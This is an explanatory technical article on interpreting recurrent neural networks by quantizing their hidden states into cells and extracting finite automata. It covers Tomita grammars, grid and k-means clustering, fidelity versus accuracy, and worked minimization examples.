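# Reading a neural network's rules by quantizing its latent states

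## What the method does and the ideas it rests on

Quantizing latent states is a way to describe how a trained neural network processes sequences, using a short list of explicit rules. As the network reads a string of symbols, it keeps information about the string so far in a vector of real numbers, called its latent state. An analyst records many of these vectors and divides the space they occupy into a finite number of regions, or cells. Quantization replaces each vector with the label of its cell. The analyst then tabulates which label follows which for each input symbol. This table is a finite-state machine, called the extracted machine, which the analyst offers as a description of the rules the network has learned. The analyst does all this post hoc, after training and without changing the network's weights.

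The older literature deals with recurrent neural networks and usually calls the task rule extraction. The review *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* defines it as finding models, typically finite state machines, that mimic a network "to a satisfactory degree" and are more transparent than the network. Much of the later debate is about what should count as satisfactory.

### From vectors to a machine

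Suppose an engineer has trained a recurrent network to accept strings of 0s and 1s that never have three 0s in a row and to reject the rest, so it should accept 1001 and reject 10001. Suppose it gets every test string right. It might be tracking how many 0s it has just read in a row, or it might have learned many short patterns that happen to cover the test strings and will fail on others. The analyst wants to know which rule the network uses, but the test score is the same either way.

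A recurrent network applies the same function at every step:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), x(t))

Here s(t) is the latent state before symbol t, x(t) is that symbol, and the trained weights determine f. In the simplest common version, f(s, x) = tanh(Us + Vx), where U and V are weight matrices, x is a vector representing the symbol, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. After the last symbol, a second, much smaller function turns the latent state into a verdict. The symbols before x(t) affect what the network does next only through s(t), so if two strings leave the network in exactly the same latent state, it will respond identically to whatever symbols follow.

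Suppose the latent space is divided into cells, and every latent state the network can reach inside cell A moves into cell B when the next symbol is 0. Then "from A, on 0, go to B" is a rule without exceptions. If every cell has exactly one successor for each symbol, and the verdict is the same throughout each cell, the vectors are no longer needed. A table listing each cell's successors and verdict gives the network's verdict on strings of any length.

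The analyst has only a sample of a real network's latent states, and some vectors in cell A may go to B on a 0 while others go to C. The table then looks non-deterministic, even though the network is deterministic. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, observed this more often when they used few cells. They note that extraction can never produce the correct machine if there are fewer cells than the true machine has states.

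### Automata, regular languages and grammars

The kind of machine in question is a deterministic finite automaton (DFA). It has five parts:

- an alphabet Σ, a finite set of input symbols;
- a finite set of states Q;
- a start state q₀, which belongs to Q;
- a transition function δ, which takes a state and a symbol and returns the next state;
- a set F of accepting states, which is a subset of Q.

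The automaton starts in q₀, follows δ once for each symbol, and accepts the string if it ends in a state that belongs to F. For the rule against three 0s, four states are enough:

| State | Situation | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Verdict if the string ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no 0 since the start or the last 1 | B | A | accept |
| B | one 0 just now | C | A | accept |
| C | two 0s just now | D | A | accept |
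| D | 000 has occurred | D | D | reject |

The automaton goes through states A, A, B, C, A on the string 1001 and accepts it. On 10001, it reaches state D at the third 0 and stays there.

A regular language is a set of strings that some DFA accepts exactly. Informally, checking whether a string belongs to the language takes only a fixed amount of memory, however long the string is. The strings that don't contain 000 form a regular language, but strings of correctly nested brackets don't, because checking them requires tracking the number of open brackets, which can grow without limit.

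Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, point out that a recurrent network fits the same five-part description, with its possible latent states in place of Q. Those states lie in a continuous space, where distance is meaningful, whereas a DFA defines no distance between its states.

A DFA can also be written as a grammar. Each arrow in its diagram is an ordered triple of state, symbol and next state, and each triple is a production rule for writing a string one symbol at a time. The table above gives the rules A → 1A, A → 0B, B → 1A, B → 0C and C → 1A, and a string may end at A, B or C. D needs no rules because no string that reaches it belongs to the language. To produce 1001, A becomes 1A, then 10B, 100C and 1001A, and stopping there leaves 1001. "Internal grammar" means the set of production rules that correspond to the extracted machine. It does not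 imply that the rules are written out anywhere in the weights.

### Which histories share a state

Two input prefixes are equivalent histories if every continuation gets the same response after either one. In the running example, 10 and 0110 are equivalent because both end in a single 0 and neither contains 000. The prefixes 10 and 100 are not equivalent, because adding a 0 turns the first into 100, which is allowed, and the second into 1000, which contains 000. Myhill and Nerode proved that a language is regular exactly when its prefixes fall into finitely many classes of equivalent histories, and that the smallest DFA for the language has one state per class. The language of strings without 000 has four classes, so the table has four states.

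A state is a class of histories with the same future, and this definition doesn't depend on where the latent states lie. An analyst who groups latent states by closeness is using distance as a convenient substitute for equivalence, which is hard to check directly. A single continuation can prove that two histories differ, but no finite list of continuations can prove them equivalent unless the analyst has a bound on the size of the machine. How far to trust distance was already an issue in the experiment that started this literature.

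Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained a network with only three hidden units to predict the next letter in strings from a small finite-state grammar. Each letter occurs in two places in the grammar, with different successors in each, so the current letter alone does not determine which letters can come next. After training the network on 60,000 strings, they tested it on 70,000 random strings, of which 0.3% were grammatical. It accepted all the grammatical strings and rejected all the others. A cluster analysis then showed that the hidden-unit activations grouped by node of the grammar, whatever the current letter was, so the network's vectors had come to correspond to the states of an automaton.

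The hidden patterns clustered by node only roughly. Within the cluster for a single node, they split further by the path that had led there, which a DFA discards. The same group had reported in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (1988) that hidden activations encode prediction-relevant information about the whole path. With more hidden units than the task required, a network could pass the same behavioural tests without forming clusters that matched the nodes, so equivalent histories can produce hidden patterns that are far apart.

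Small differences between vectors can also be part of the rule. In a further experiment, Cleeremans and colleagues limited strings to eight letters, which made the legal continuations depend on how long the string already was. A network with 15 hidden units learned to use small differences in activation to tell a six-letter prefix from a seven-letter one with the same ending. Those differences had reflected only the path taken through the original grammar, but with the length limit they marked which letters could legally come next. An analyst who merged the nearby vectors would have lost the rule.

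Putting non-equivalent histories in the same cell is a more serious error than putting equivalent histories in separate cells. If equivalent histories are separated, the machine has a redundant state, which can be removed by minimization, a standard procedure that merges states that behave identically on all future inputs. If non-equivalent histories share a cell, the machine is wrong, and minimization cannot recover the lost distinction. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes this as the danger of a partition that is too coarse, and adds that there is no known method for setting the resolution in advance.

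### Agreeing with the network and being right

Cluster diagrams show that something like states exists, but they are not yet a machine. The step to complete automata came in the next few years, most visibly from Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992), in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*. They were not alone: Watrous and Kuhn (1991), in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, also demonstrated a way to extract an automaton from a trained network. ("Second-order" means that the weights act on products of a hidden value and an input value, an arrangement that closely matches the form of a transition table.)

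*Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, a companion conference paper by the 1992 group, describes an extraction that recovered a grammar exactly. A program generated a random grammar whose smallest DFA has ten states, and the researchers trained their networks on 1,000 strings without looking at the grammar. They divided the range of each hidden unit into equal intervals, recorded the transitions, and minimized the result to get the correct ten-state automaton. They then tested the networks on all 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols. Every network made some mistakes, usually on fewer than 1% of the strings, while the extracted automaton classifies strings of any length correctly.

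Fidelity is how often the extracted machine agrees with the network, whether or not the network is right. Accuracy is how often the machine, or the network, agrees with the true rule that produced the data. The ten-state automaton has perfect accuracy but imperfect fidelity, because the network makes mistakes. Since both can only accept or reject a string, they disagree on exactly the strings that the network gets wrong. The method therefore fully succeeds at recovering an unknown grammar here, but its description of the network leaves out the errors, which may be what an inspector most wants to see.

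Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma and resolves it by splitting the field by goal. Evaluations should drop fidelity when the network is a tool for finding good rules, and drop accuracy when the goal is to understand the network. Asking which rule the no-000 network uses is an attempt to understand the network, so the answer should be judged by fidelity. Researchers often build fidelity into the extraction procedure. *Inducing Regular Grammars Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), for example, uses the smallest number of cells that yields a machine matching the network's classifications on more than 99% of a validation set.

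Measuring fidelity requires only the network's outputs, but building the machine by quantization also requires its hidden states. The literature routinely calls these networks black boxes, meaning that they are hard to interpret, not that their internals are inaccessible. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022), for example, describes a "blackbox" network but requires the hidden-state vector after every prefix and a score for whether each prefix belongs to the language. Someone who can only submit strings and see the network's verdicts therefore cannot use quantization, though some other extraction methods need only those verdicts.

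Access to activations also allows supervised probing, which tests latent states for a property the analyst chose beforehand, whereas extraction starts with no list of states to look for. Michalenko and colleagues applied probing to networks for about 500 regular languages. They trained decoders to predict the current state of each language's smallest DFA from the network's latent state, so they needed to have those DFAs first. The decoders were often not very accurate until the researchers merged some of the DFA's states into larger ones, which suggests that a network can work with coarser distinctions than those in the smallest DFA.

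### Test languages, random processes and transformers

The rule against three 0s is the fourth of the Tomita grammars, seven small regular languages that Tomita proposed in 1982. They have been the standard test set for extraction ever since. The list below is from Wang and colleagues; the example strings are added here.

| Number | Strings in the language | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
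| 1 | only 1s | 111 | 101 |
| 2 | repetitions of 10 | 1010 | 110 |
| 3 | an odd run of 1s is always followed by an even run of 0s | 100 | 10 |
| 4 | no 000 anywhere | 1001 | 10001 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 0110 | 011 |
| 6 | the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of 3 | 111 | 001 |
| 7 | 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, any of them possibly absent | 011001 | 1010 |

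Definitions vary a little between papers. *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar* describes the fourth language as rejecting strings with "more than three" 0s in a row, but that rule would need five states and the paper gives four, so the wording is probably a mistake. The set is useful because the correct automaton is known for every grammar. But fidelity and accuracy figures mean little without knowing which strings were tested, because random samples can be very unbalanced. Wang and colleagues, for example, drew 100,000 strings of length 200 for each grammar and kept the natural proportion of members to non-members. Fewer than one in ten million strings of that length avoid 000, so a machine that rejected everything would score nearly 100% on the fourth grammar.

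Acceptance and rejection leave no room for chance, and many networks learn to predict sequences that are partly random. A standard model of such sequences is the hidden Markov model (HMM), a process whose unseen state moves by fixed probabilities and emits a visible symbol at each step. Imagine someone who tosses either a fair coin or one that lands heads nine times in ten, and who switches coins after each toss with probability 0.1. An observer gets only the heads and tails. The best the observer can do is to keep a belief state: the probabilities an ideal observer assigns to the hidden states, given the symbols so far. From even odds, one head raises the probability that the biased coin comes next to about 0.61, and a second head raises it to about 0.69. In general, if b(i) is the current probability of hidden state i, and P(j, x | i) is the probability that the process emits x and moves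 from i to j, the new belief is

b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) P(j, x | i) / Σₖ Σᵢ b(i) P(k, x | i)

Like the recurrent update, this computes a new vector from only the old vector and the latest symbol. Histories that lead to the same belief state give the same odds for every continuation, so they are equivalent in a probabilistic sense. But a small number of hidden states can produce many belief states. The coin example has two hidden states, and every further head in an unbroken run produces a belief that has not occurred before.

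Transformers, the architecture of today's large language models, fit this description less well. At each layer, a transformer computes a separate activation vector for every position in the string, rather than carrying one vector forward from symbol to symbol. It computes each vector by combining the vectors from the layer below at that position and earlier ones, using weights that depend on their contents, an operation called attention. An analyst can still pick a layer, treat the activation at each position as the latent state, quantize it and record which label follows which. But the equation s(t+1) = f(s(t), x(t)) does not hold for these activations, because the next one can also depend on what the network computed at earlier positions. Two strings may therefore have the same current activation at that layer and still diverge after reading the same next symbol, which cannot happen in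 a recurrent network if the full latent state is the same.

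## Recording latent states and dividing them into cells

### Which strings to run

Before quantizing anything, the analyst has to run the network on some strings and save the vectors. The choice of strings determines which states can appear. With the rule against three 0s, an analyst who runs only strings that obey the rule will never see how the network represents "000 has occurred", so the extracted machine will have no such state. With long random strings, most of the data describes that one state of the correct machine. Three 0s in a row first appear after 14 random symbols on average, so in a random string of length 200, more than nine in ten of the saved vectors come after that point, when the verdict can no longer change. A clustering method that counts every vector equally may split that state into several and merge the rare ones.

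Both the minimum and maximum string lengths matter. In their 2017 experiments on second-order networks, Wang and colleagues used strings of 3 to 15 symbols. The correct automata for Tomita grammars 3, 4 and 7 have 5, 4 and 5 states, but the extracted ones had 6, 5 and 7. The researchers attribute the extra states to the minimum length, because the extracted machines made errors on accepted strings with fewer than three symbols. The networks had not been trained on strings that short, so the extra states may accurately reflect what the networks learned even though they don't belong in the correct automata.

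Long strings can take a network into parts of its latent space that short ones never reach. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 25 networks with eight hidden units each on 1,000 strings from a random ten-state automaton. The networks misclassified an average of 0.84% of strings of up to 15 symbols, but 4.6% of random strings of length 100. Omlin and Giles attribute this to internal states becoming less stable as the string grows, and they note that large test sets with many long strings reach many more cells than the extraction visits. Recording only short strings produces tidier clusters that don't show this instability.

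Wang and colleagues report an extreme case for the fourth grammar. After 40 passes through the training data, one network classified all the short test strings correctly but fewer than 1% of the strings of length 200. (The paper labels these figures as errors in its table but treats them as accuracies in its text.) The machine they extracted from that network classified all the long strings correctly. The extraction therefore recovered the grammar but misdescribed the network's behavior on more than 99% of the long strings.

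### Which vectors to save

In a simple recurrent network with one hidden layer, the hidden vector is the whole latent state. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a later design, carries two vectors from symbol to symbol, an output vector and a separate memory vector. Gates, which are learned factors between 0 and 1, control how much of the memory the network keeps and how much reaches the output. If the analyst saves only the output vector, two strings can have identical records but lead to different behaviour because their memory vectors differ. The same problem can occur if the analyst saves only one layer of a network with several recurrent layers. Joining all the carried vectors into one avoids this problem but makes the space larger and harder to divide.

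The analyst should save a latent vector after every symbol, since every prefix needs a label. Wang and colleagues closed each string with an end marker and read the network's accept-or-reject decision after it. By that point the network needs to retain only that decision, so vectors saved only there might form two groups, however many states the language requires.

Rescaling changes which vectors count as close. Most clustering methods use squared distance, so a unit whose values spread ten times as widely as another's counts a hundred times as much. Sigmoid units stay between 0 and 1, which limits this imbalance. Rectified linear units, which set negative values to zero and leave positive ones unchanged, have no upper limit. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) excluded them from the experiments in *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* for this reason. Dividing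 each unit by its standard deviation gives all units equal weight, but it also magnifies units that carry only noise.

Reducing the number of dimensions is riskier. Principal component analysis, the usual method, drops the directions in which the vectors vary least, and these can carry part of the rule. In the length-limited experiment by Cleeremans and colleagues, for example, a projection that dropped the small differences in activation would have hidden the length limit. Two-dimensional plots are still useful for looking at the data. Omlin and Giles drew the states of a four-unit network for the no-000 rule as six plots, one for each pair of units, and clusters are visible in them, but their algorithm divides the full space.

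### Equal grids

The oldest way to divide the space is to cut the range of each of the N hidden units into q intervals of equal size. If a unit's value sᵢ lies between 0 and 1, the number of its interval is

cᵢ = min(⌊q sᵢ⌋, q − 1)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and the minimum only deals with the case sᵢ = 1. The label of the latent state is the list (c₁, …, c_N). There is nothing to fit, and computing a label takes N multiplications.

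The number of possible cells is q^N. With two units and q = 3 there are 3² = 9, and with eight units and q = 10 there are 10⁸. A layer of 512 units has more than 10¹⁵⁴ cells even at q = 2. A trained network visits only some of these cells. In a small worked example by Omlin and Giles, with two units and q = 3, the extraction reached six of the nine. A sample of a million vectors can occupy at most a million cells, but in a large space nearly every vector may land in a cell of its own. If no cell recurs, the transition table only lists the strings the analyst ran. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* calls the growth in the number of states "state explosion", and says the grid has given good results on simple recurrent networks and small automata.

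A grid also has fixed boundaries, whether or not they fall in gaps in the data. Omlin and Giles treat a value above 0.5 in one of the hidden units as "accept". This threshold is a cell boundary if q is even, but if q is odd it lies in the middle of an interval, so a single cell can contain both accepting and rejecting states.

### K-means, codebooks and trees

K-means fits the cells to the data. The analyst chooses a number K, and the algorithm looks for K centres μ₁, …, μ_K that make the total squared distance from each vector to its nearest centre as small as possible:

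J = Σₜ minₖ ‖sₜ − μₖ‖²

The algorithm starts from K provisional centres, often K of the vectors picked at random. It assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its assigned vectors, and repeats both steps until no assignment changes. With n vectors and N units, each round takes about nKN multiplications, or 30 million for 100,000 vectors, 15 centres and 20 units. The main advantage over the grid is that adding units does not add cells, though it does make each round slower. J never rises from one round to the next, so the algorithm always stops, but it may stop with J well above its minimum. The usual remedy is to run it from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest J.

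A codebook is a learned list of K reference vectors e₁, …, e_K. As in K-means, a latent state takes the label of the nearest one. The difference lies in the fitting: the algorithm reads the vectors in small batches and updates the codebook with moving averages, so it never has to hold the whole data set in memory. For each entry it keeps a running count wₖ and a running sum mₖ:

wₖ ← γwₖ + (1 − γ) × (number of vectors in the batch nearest to eₖ)

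mₖ ← γmₖ + (1 − γ) × (sum of those vectors)

eₖ = mₖ / wₖ

The constant γ, a little below 1, controls how slowly the codebook entries move. Suppose γ = 0.9 and an entry is at (0.50, 0.80) with a count of 2, so its running sum is (1.00, 1.60). If one vector in the next batch, (0.60, 0.80), is nearest to it, the count becomes 1.9, the sum becomes (0.96, 1.52), and the entry moves to about (0.505, 0.80). If no vector is nearest to an entry, its count and sum shrink by the same factor and it stays where it is. An entry that starts far from the data can therefore stay unused permanently, unless the analyst moves it by hand. Finding a label takes about KN multiplications, as in K-means. A codebook fitted after the network is trained gives much the same kind of cells as K-means. A codebook can also be part of the network during training, but that is a different procedure and belongs with discrete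 layers.

Hierarchical clustering builds a tree of groupings, from which the analyst can then choose the number of cells. Each vector starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly joins the two closest clusters until only one remains. Cutting the tree at different heights gives different numbers of cells, and every finer division fits inside the coarser ones. The analyst can see which cell splits when K goes from 4 to 5, whereas two separate runs of K-means may draw unrelated boundaries. The standard method compares every pair of vectors, which means computing about five billion distances for 100,000 vectors. The tree also doesn't assign cells to vectors outside the sample, so the analyst needs an extra rule for new strings, such as taking the nearest cluster mean. *Analyzing Recurrent Neural Network by Probabilistic Abstraction* (Dong, 2019) used hierarchical clustering to find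 a suitable level of detail for each task, and reported significantly better results than earlier extraction methods on several real-world data sets. Its method also replaced deterministic automata with probabilistic ones, so the clustering may account for only part of the improvement.

### Six states divided by hand

This example uses made-up numbers for a network with two hidden units that has learned the no-000 rule. The table gives the network's latent state after each of six prefixes, along with the matching state of the correct automaton: A for no 0 since the last 1, B for one 0, and C for two.

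| Prefix | Latent state | Correct state | Grid, q = 2 | Grid, q = 3 | Grid, q = 4 | K-means, K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.10, 0.20) | A | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| 11 | (0.10, 0.10) | A | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| 10 | (0.45, 0.80) | B | (0, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 3) | 2 |
| 110 | (0.55, 0.80) | B | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 3) | 2 |
| 100 | (0.90, 0.80) | C | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, 3) | 3 |
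| 1100 | (0.90, 0.90) | C | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, 3) | 3 |

K-means starts here with the states after 1, 10 and 100 as its centres. The state after 11 is 0.10 from the first centre and much further from the others, so it joins the first group. The state after 110 is 0.10 from the second centre and 0.35 from the third, so it joins the second group. The state after 1100 joins the third. The group means are then (0.10, 0.15), (0.50, 0.80) and (0.90, 0.85). No vector changes group in the next round, so the algorithm stops with J = 0.015, and its cells match the correct states.

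The grid with q = 2 also uses three cells, but its wall at 0.5 separates the equivalent histories 10 and 110. It also leaves 110 in the same cell as 100, after which another 0 is forbidden, so no table built on these cells can express the rule. With q = 3, the walls happen to fall in the gaps and the division is correct. With q = 4, a wall again separates 10 from 110, but B and C stay apart, so the only error is a redundant state that minimization can remove.

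K-means can fail on the same six points. If the starting centres are the states after 1, 11 and 10, the first two centres keep one vector each and the third takes the other four. The third centre moves to the mean of its four vectors, (0.70, 0.825), and is still the nearest centre to all of them. The algorithm therefore stops with B and C merged and J = 0.1725, more than eleven times the value from the better start.

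### How many cells

If there are too few cells, non-equivalent histories share a cell. In the example, the best division into two cells merges B and C. Too many cells do less harm but require more observations. Each cell needs a successor for every input symbol, so a machine with 100 cells and two symbols needs 200 transitions, and the analyst has to observe each of them often enough to trust it. Minimization removes a redundant state only if its transitions are right.

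The finest possible division treats every distinct vector as a separate state. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) does this in its study of a parity task. It defines the states as the hidden representations after each input sequence and finds the transitions by following the network from one to the next. This avoids errors from merging different vectors, but the states can then be reduced to a readable set only by comparing how they behave.

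Minimizing J is not enough to choose K, because adding centres always allows a lower value. In the constructed example, the lowest possible J is 0.1775 for two centres, 0.015 for three and 0.010 for four. The large drop followed by a small one suggests K = 3, though real data is seldom this clear. A common alternative is the silhouette coefficient. For each vector, let a be its average distance to the other vectors in its own cluster, and b its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The coefficient is (b − a) / max(a, b), which is close to 1 when the clusters are compact and far apart. For the state after 10, with K = 3, a is 0.10 and b is about 0.46, so the coefficient is about 0.78.

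Wang and colleagues computed silhouette coefficients for second-order networks on all seven Tomita grammars. The clusters were much less well separated when K was below 6, and beyond a certain K the coefficient hardly changed. They suggest that the additional centres pick up only a few outliers, which minimization later absorbs. This is a reason to choose a generous K. But the silhouette measures only geometry, so a high value does not show that the vectors in a cluster have the same future.

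A grid requires a similar choice of q. Omlin and Giles tried every value from 2 to 10 on each of their networks. At q = 2 or 3, some of the resulting machines misclassified strings that the network had been trained on. In one network, q = 3, 6 and 8 gave three different automata even after minimization, and all three classified the training strings correctly. Agreement with the training data therefore does not determine q, so Omlin and Giles prefer the smallest machine that classifies those strings correctly. They also found that the machine can stay the same over a range of q. This is stronger evidence for a machine than success at a single value, because the result does not depend on the position of a single cell boundary.

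A more direct check is to measure fidelity as K changes. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) flipped the labels of four training strings, so that a network might learn something other than the true rule, and extracted machines with K = 20. They report a single trial on each of grammars 3, 4 and 7. For four of the five architectures, the machine agreed with its network on at least 89% of the test strings. For the fifth, a multiplicative integration network (MI-RNN), which multiplies the contributions of the input and the hidden state, agreement was 98%, 69% and 40% on the three grammars. The MI-RNN's agreement rose as they increased K from 6 to 30, so part of the poor agreement came from the division into cells rather than the network.

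### K-means on the Tomita grammars

The most systematic test of K-means extraction is the series of studies that Wang, Giles and their co-workers published in 2017 and 2018. The results apply to networks that were small even for that time and to seven simple languages. In the first study, Wang and colleagues trained ten second-order networks on each grammar, each with a different random initial hidden state, until all ten classified the short test strings perfectly. They then ran the extraction on every network with each K from 3 to 15, for a total of 130 extractions per grammar. They counted an extraction as successful if the resulting machine classified every test string correctly.

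The success rate was 100% on grammar 1 and 50% on grammar 3, and it averaged 75% over the seven grammars. These figures include values of K that were too small to work. A correct machine for grammar 3 needs at least five states, so the 20 extractions with K = 3 or 4 would have failed whatever the networks had learned. For every grammar except 1 and 2, the machines were inaccurate and varied widely when K was below 8, and they improved sharply at larger values. A user who starts with K around 12 should expect a success rate above 75% on these languages.

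The random initial states were a response to an objection Kolen raised in 1994. In some networks, he argued, tiny differences between hidden vectors grow exponentially, so any division into cells will produce transitions that look random. Wang and colleagues found that the initial state made little difference once K was large enough, and concluded that extraction is insensitive to it. But they varied the initial state before training and then trained each network to perfection. This shows that training reaches usable clusters from many starting points. It does not test Kolen's argument, which is about what happens to two nearby vectors inside one trained network.

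The size of the network and the length of training also affected the result. On grammar 3, networks with more than 20 hidden units gave the correct machine for most values of K, while smaller networks did so for a narrower range of K. Clusters could form before the network had finished learning. After ten passes through the data for grammar 3, one network classified only 9% of the strings of length 200 correctly, yet the machine extracted from it was already correct. On grammar 5, which accepts strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, neither the network nor the machine was correct until about 800 passes, when both became perfect.

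The 2018 comparison applied the same procedure to five architectures: second-order networks, MI-RNNs, simple (Elman) networks, LSTMs and gated recurrent unit networks (GRUs), which have gates but carry only one vector. All five fitted their training data perfectly. They could all produce correct machines on the easier grammars, though for most architectures the success rate rarely exceeded 50% outside grammar 1. Machines were often almost correct. For example, Elman networks with tanh units produced machines with almost 100% accuracy on grammar 2, but only about one in ten was exactly right.

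On grammars 5 and 6, the second-order networks gave correct machines, but the Elman networks, LSTMs and GRUs never did. The paper contradicts itself about the MI-RNN. One passage says that only second-order networks succeeded on grammar 5, while another, like the verification paper, says that MI-RNNs succeeded on both grammars. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to how close accepted and rejected strings are. In grammar 5, changing any single symbol of an accepted string makes it a rejected one, so the network can't ignore any position. The number of states doesn't explain the failures, since the smallest automata for grammars 5 and 6 have only four and three states.

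That explains why these grammars are hard to learn, but the LSTMs and GRUs had learned their training sets. Wang and colleagues suggest that gated networks may not keep different states in separate regions of space, and that the gates may distinguish the states instead. K-means would then have no gaps to detect. Another possible explanation is that part of the LSTM's state was missing from the data, because the paper describes clustering the hidden vector and may have left out the memory vector. This can't account for the GRU, which has no second vector. The networks for grammar 5 also had about 25 times as many parameters as those for most of the other grammars, so the hardest language had the largest latent spaces. And no extraction in the comparison used more than 15 cells, although the MI-RNN results show that fidelity can keep improving beyond that. The experiments show that K-means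 with up to 15 centres failed on these gated networks, but not whether a finer division would have found their states.

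## Building a machine from the cells

Dividing the latent space gives the analyst a list of possible states. A machine also needs a start state, an accept or reject label for each state, and a transition from each state for every input symbol. Omlin and Giles's 1996 algorithm finds all of these by running the network.

### Searching cell by cell

The algorithm uses a grid that divides the range of each of the N hidden units into q equal intervals, but the same search would work on any other division.

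1. Put the network in its initial latent state, before any input. The cell that holds this vector is the start state, and the vector becomes that cell's representative.
2. Take the earliest discovered cell that has no arrows yet. Feed the network each input symbol in turn, restarting from the cell's representative each time, and look up the cell where the new vector lands.
3. Draw an arrow for that symbol from the old cell to the new one. If this is the first vector to land in the new cell, keep it as the representative. If the search has visited the cell before, drop the vector.
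4. Label each cell "accept" or "reject" according to the output unit's value in the representative.
5. When every discovered cell has its arrows, stop and minimize the machine.

The search is breadth-first. It takes the earliest cells first, so it tries all the shorter strings before any longer ones. Dropping vectors in step 3 prunes the search, so the network runs only once per symbol for each discovered cell, and there are at most q^N cells. Without pruning, the number of strings from a two-symbol alphabet would double at every step, and the search would never end.

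The search generates its own strings, so gaps in a sample that someone else chose don't affect it. However, it only works if the analyst can restart the network from a stored vector.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) describes the method as using a single sample vector from each cell to define the cell's transitions and whether it accepts or rejects the input. The resulting machine is therefore always deterministic, even if other vectors in the same cell would have led to different cells, and the search does not detect such conflicts.

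*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* traces the network's transitions in much the same way, but without cells. Its machine becomes finite only if enough sequences produce the same hidden vector that every transition eventually leads to a state already on the list. On a grid, two vectors count as the same state if they share a cell, so the search must end whether or not the network's own states coincide.

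The search may not end soon, however. Weiss and colleagues ran the grid search with q = 2, the coarsest useful setting, on gated recurrent networks with at least 50 hidden units. They stopped each run after 1,000 seconds, before it had produced a complete machine. The partial machines often had more than 60,000 states. Many of their arrows were missing, so on almost every string of length 1,000 the machine reached a missing arrow before it could accept or reject the string. On the strings it could process, it was often more than 99% accurate, but even the smallest of these networks had 2⁵⁰ possible cells, about a million billion. Weiss and colleagues point out that each vector may therefore have had a cell to itself, in which case the machine was repeating the network's own answers.

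### The search on the no-000 network

Omlin and Giles illustrate the algorithm with a network for the rule against three 0s in a row, using two hidden units and q = 3. The machine below fits their description. (Their text gives the two moves out of state 1 the other way round, but a machine built like that would accept 000, so this is probably a slip.)

| State | First string to reach it | Next on 0 | Next on 1 | Verdict |
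|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the empty string | 2 | 1 | accept |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | accept |
| 3 | 00 | 5 | 4 | accept |
| 4 | 01 | 2 | 1 | accept |
| 5 | 000 | 5 | 6 | reject |
| 6 | 0001 | 6 | 5 | reject |

The search starts in state 1. Reading a 0 moves the network to a new cell, which becomes state 2. Reading a 1 produces a vector in the starting cell, so the search draws an arrow from state 1 to itself and drops the vector. It never tries 10 or 11, because it treats the network after a 1 as if the network had read nothing.

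From state 2, a 0 leads to state 3 and a 1 to state 4, both new. From state 3, a 0 leads to state 5, the first rejecting state, and a 1 leads to state 4. Neither input leads from state 4 to a new state. From state 5, a 0 leads back to state 5 and a 1 leads to state 6, which is new. Neither input leads from state 6 to a new state. By then the search has run the network 12 times, twice for each of six cells, and has not reached the other three cells of the grid.

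The machine is already correct. It accepts 1001, passing through states 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4. It rejects 10001 because the third 0 takes it to state 5, and from there it can only alternate between two rejecting states. But it has six states, while the rule needs only four.

### Minimizing by hand

Minimization begins by assuming that states with the same verdict are the same, then splits them wherever the arrows prove otherwise.

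The first division separates the accepting states {1, 2, 3, 4} from the rejecting states {5, 6}. On reading a 0, state 3 goes to a rejecting state, while states 1, 2 and 4 go to accepting ones, so state 3 needs its own group. The groups are now {1, 2, 4}, {3} and {5, 6}.

In the next round, state 2 goes to state 3 on a 0, while states 1 and 4 both go to state 2. State 3 is now in its own group, so state 2 must also be separated from states 1 and 4. The groups are now {1, 4}, {2}, {3} and {5, 6}.

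No group splits after that. States 1 and 4 have identical rows in the table. The rows for 5 and 6 differ, but every transition from either state leads to 5 or 6. Replacing each group with a single state gives the four-state automaton for the rule: {1, 4} is "no 0 since the start or the last 1", {2} is "one 0 just now", {3} is "two 0s just now" and {5, 6} is "000 has occurred".

Each split also gives a string that proves the states are different. Adding a 0 separates state 3 from state 1, since 000 breaks the rule and a single 0 doesn't. Adding 00 separates state 2 from state 1 in the same way.

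The smallest DFA for a language is unique, apart from the names of its states. If the machines extracted at q = 4 and q = 7 minimize to the same DFA, they accept exactly the same strings, even if their transition tables differ.

Minimization uses only the table, not the network, so it cannot repair a wrong arrow. Suppose the representative of state 4 lies near a wall of the grid, and a 0 sends it to state 3 instead of state 2. The machine then wrongly rejects 0100, which contains no 000. States 1 and 4 no longer have the same future, so they cannot merge, and the minimized machine has five states instead of four.

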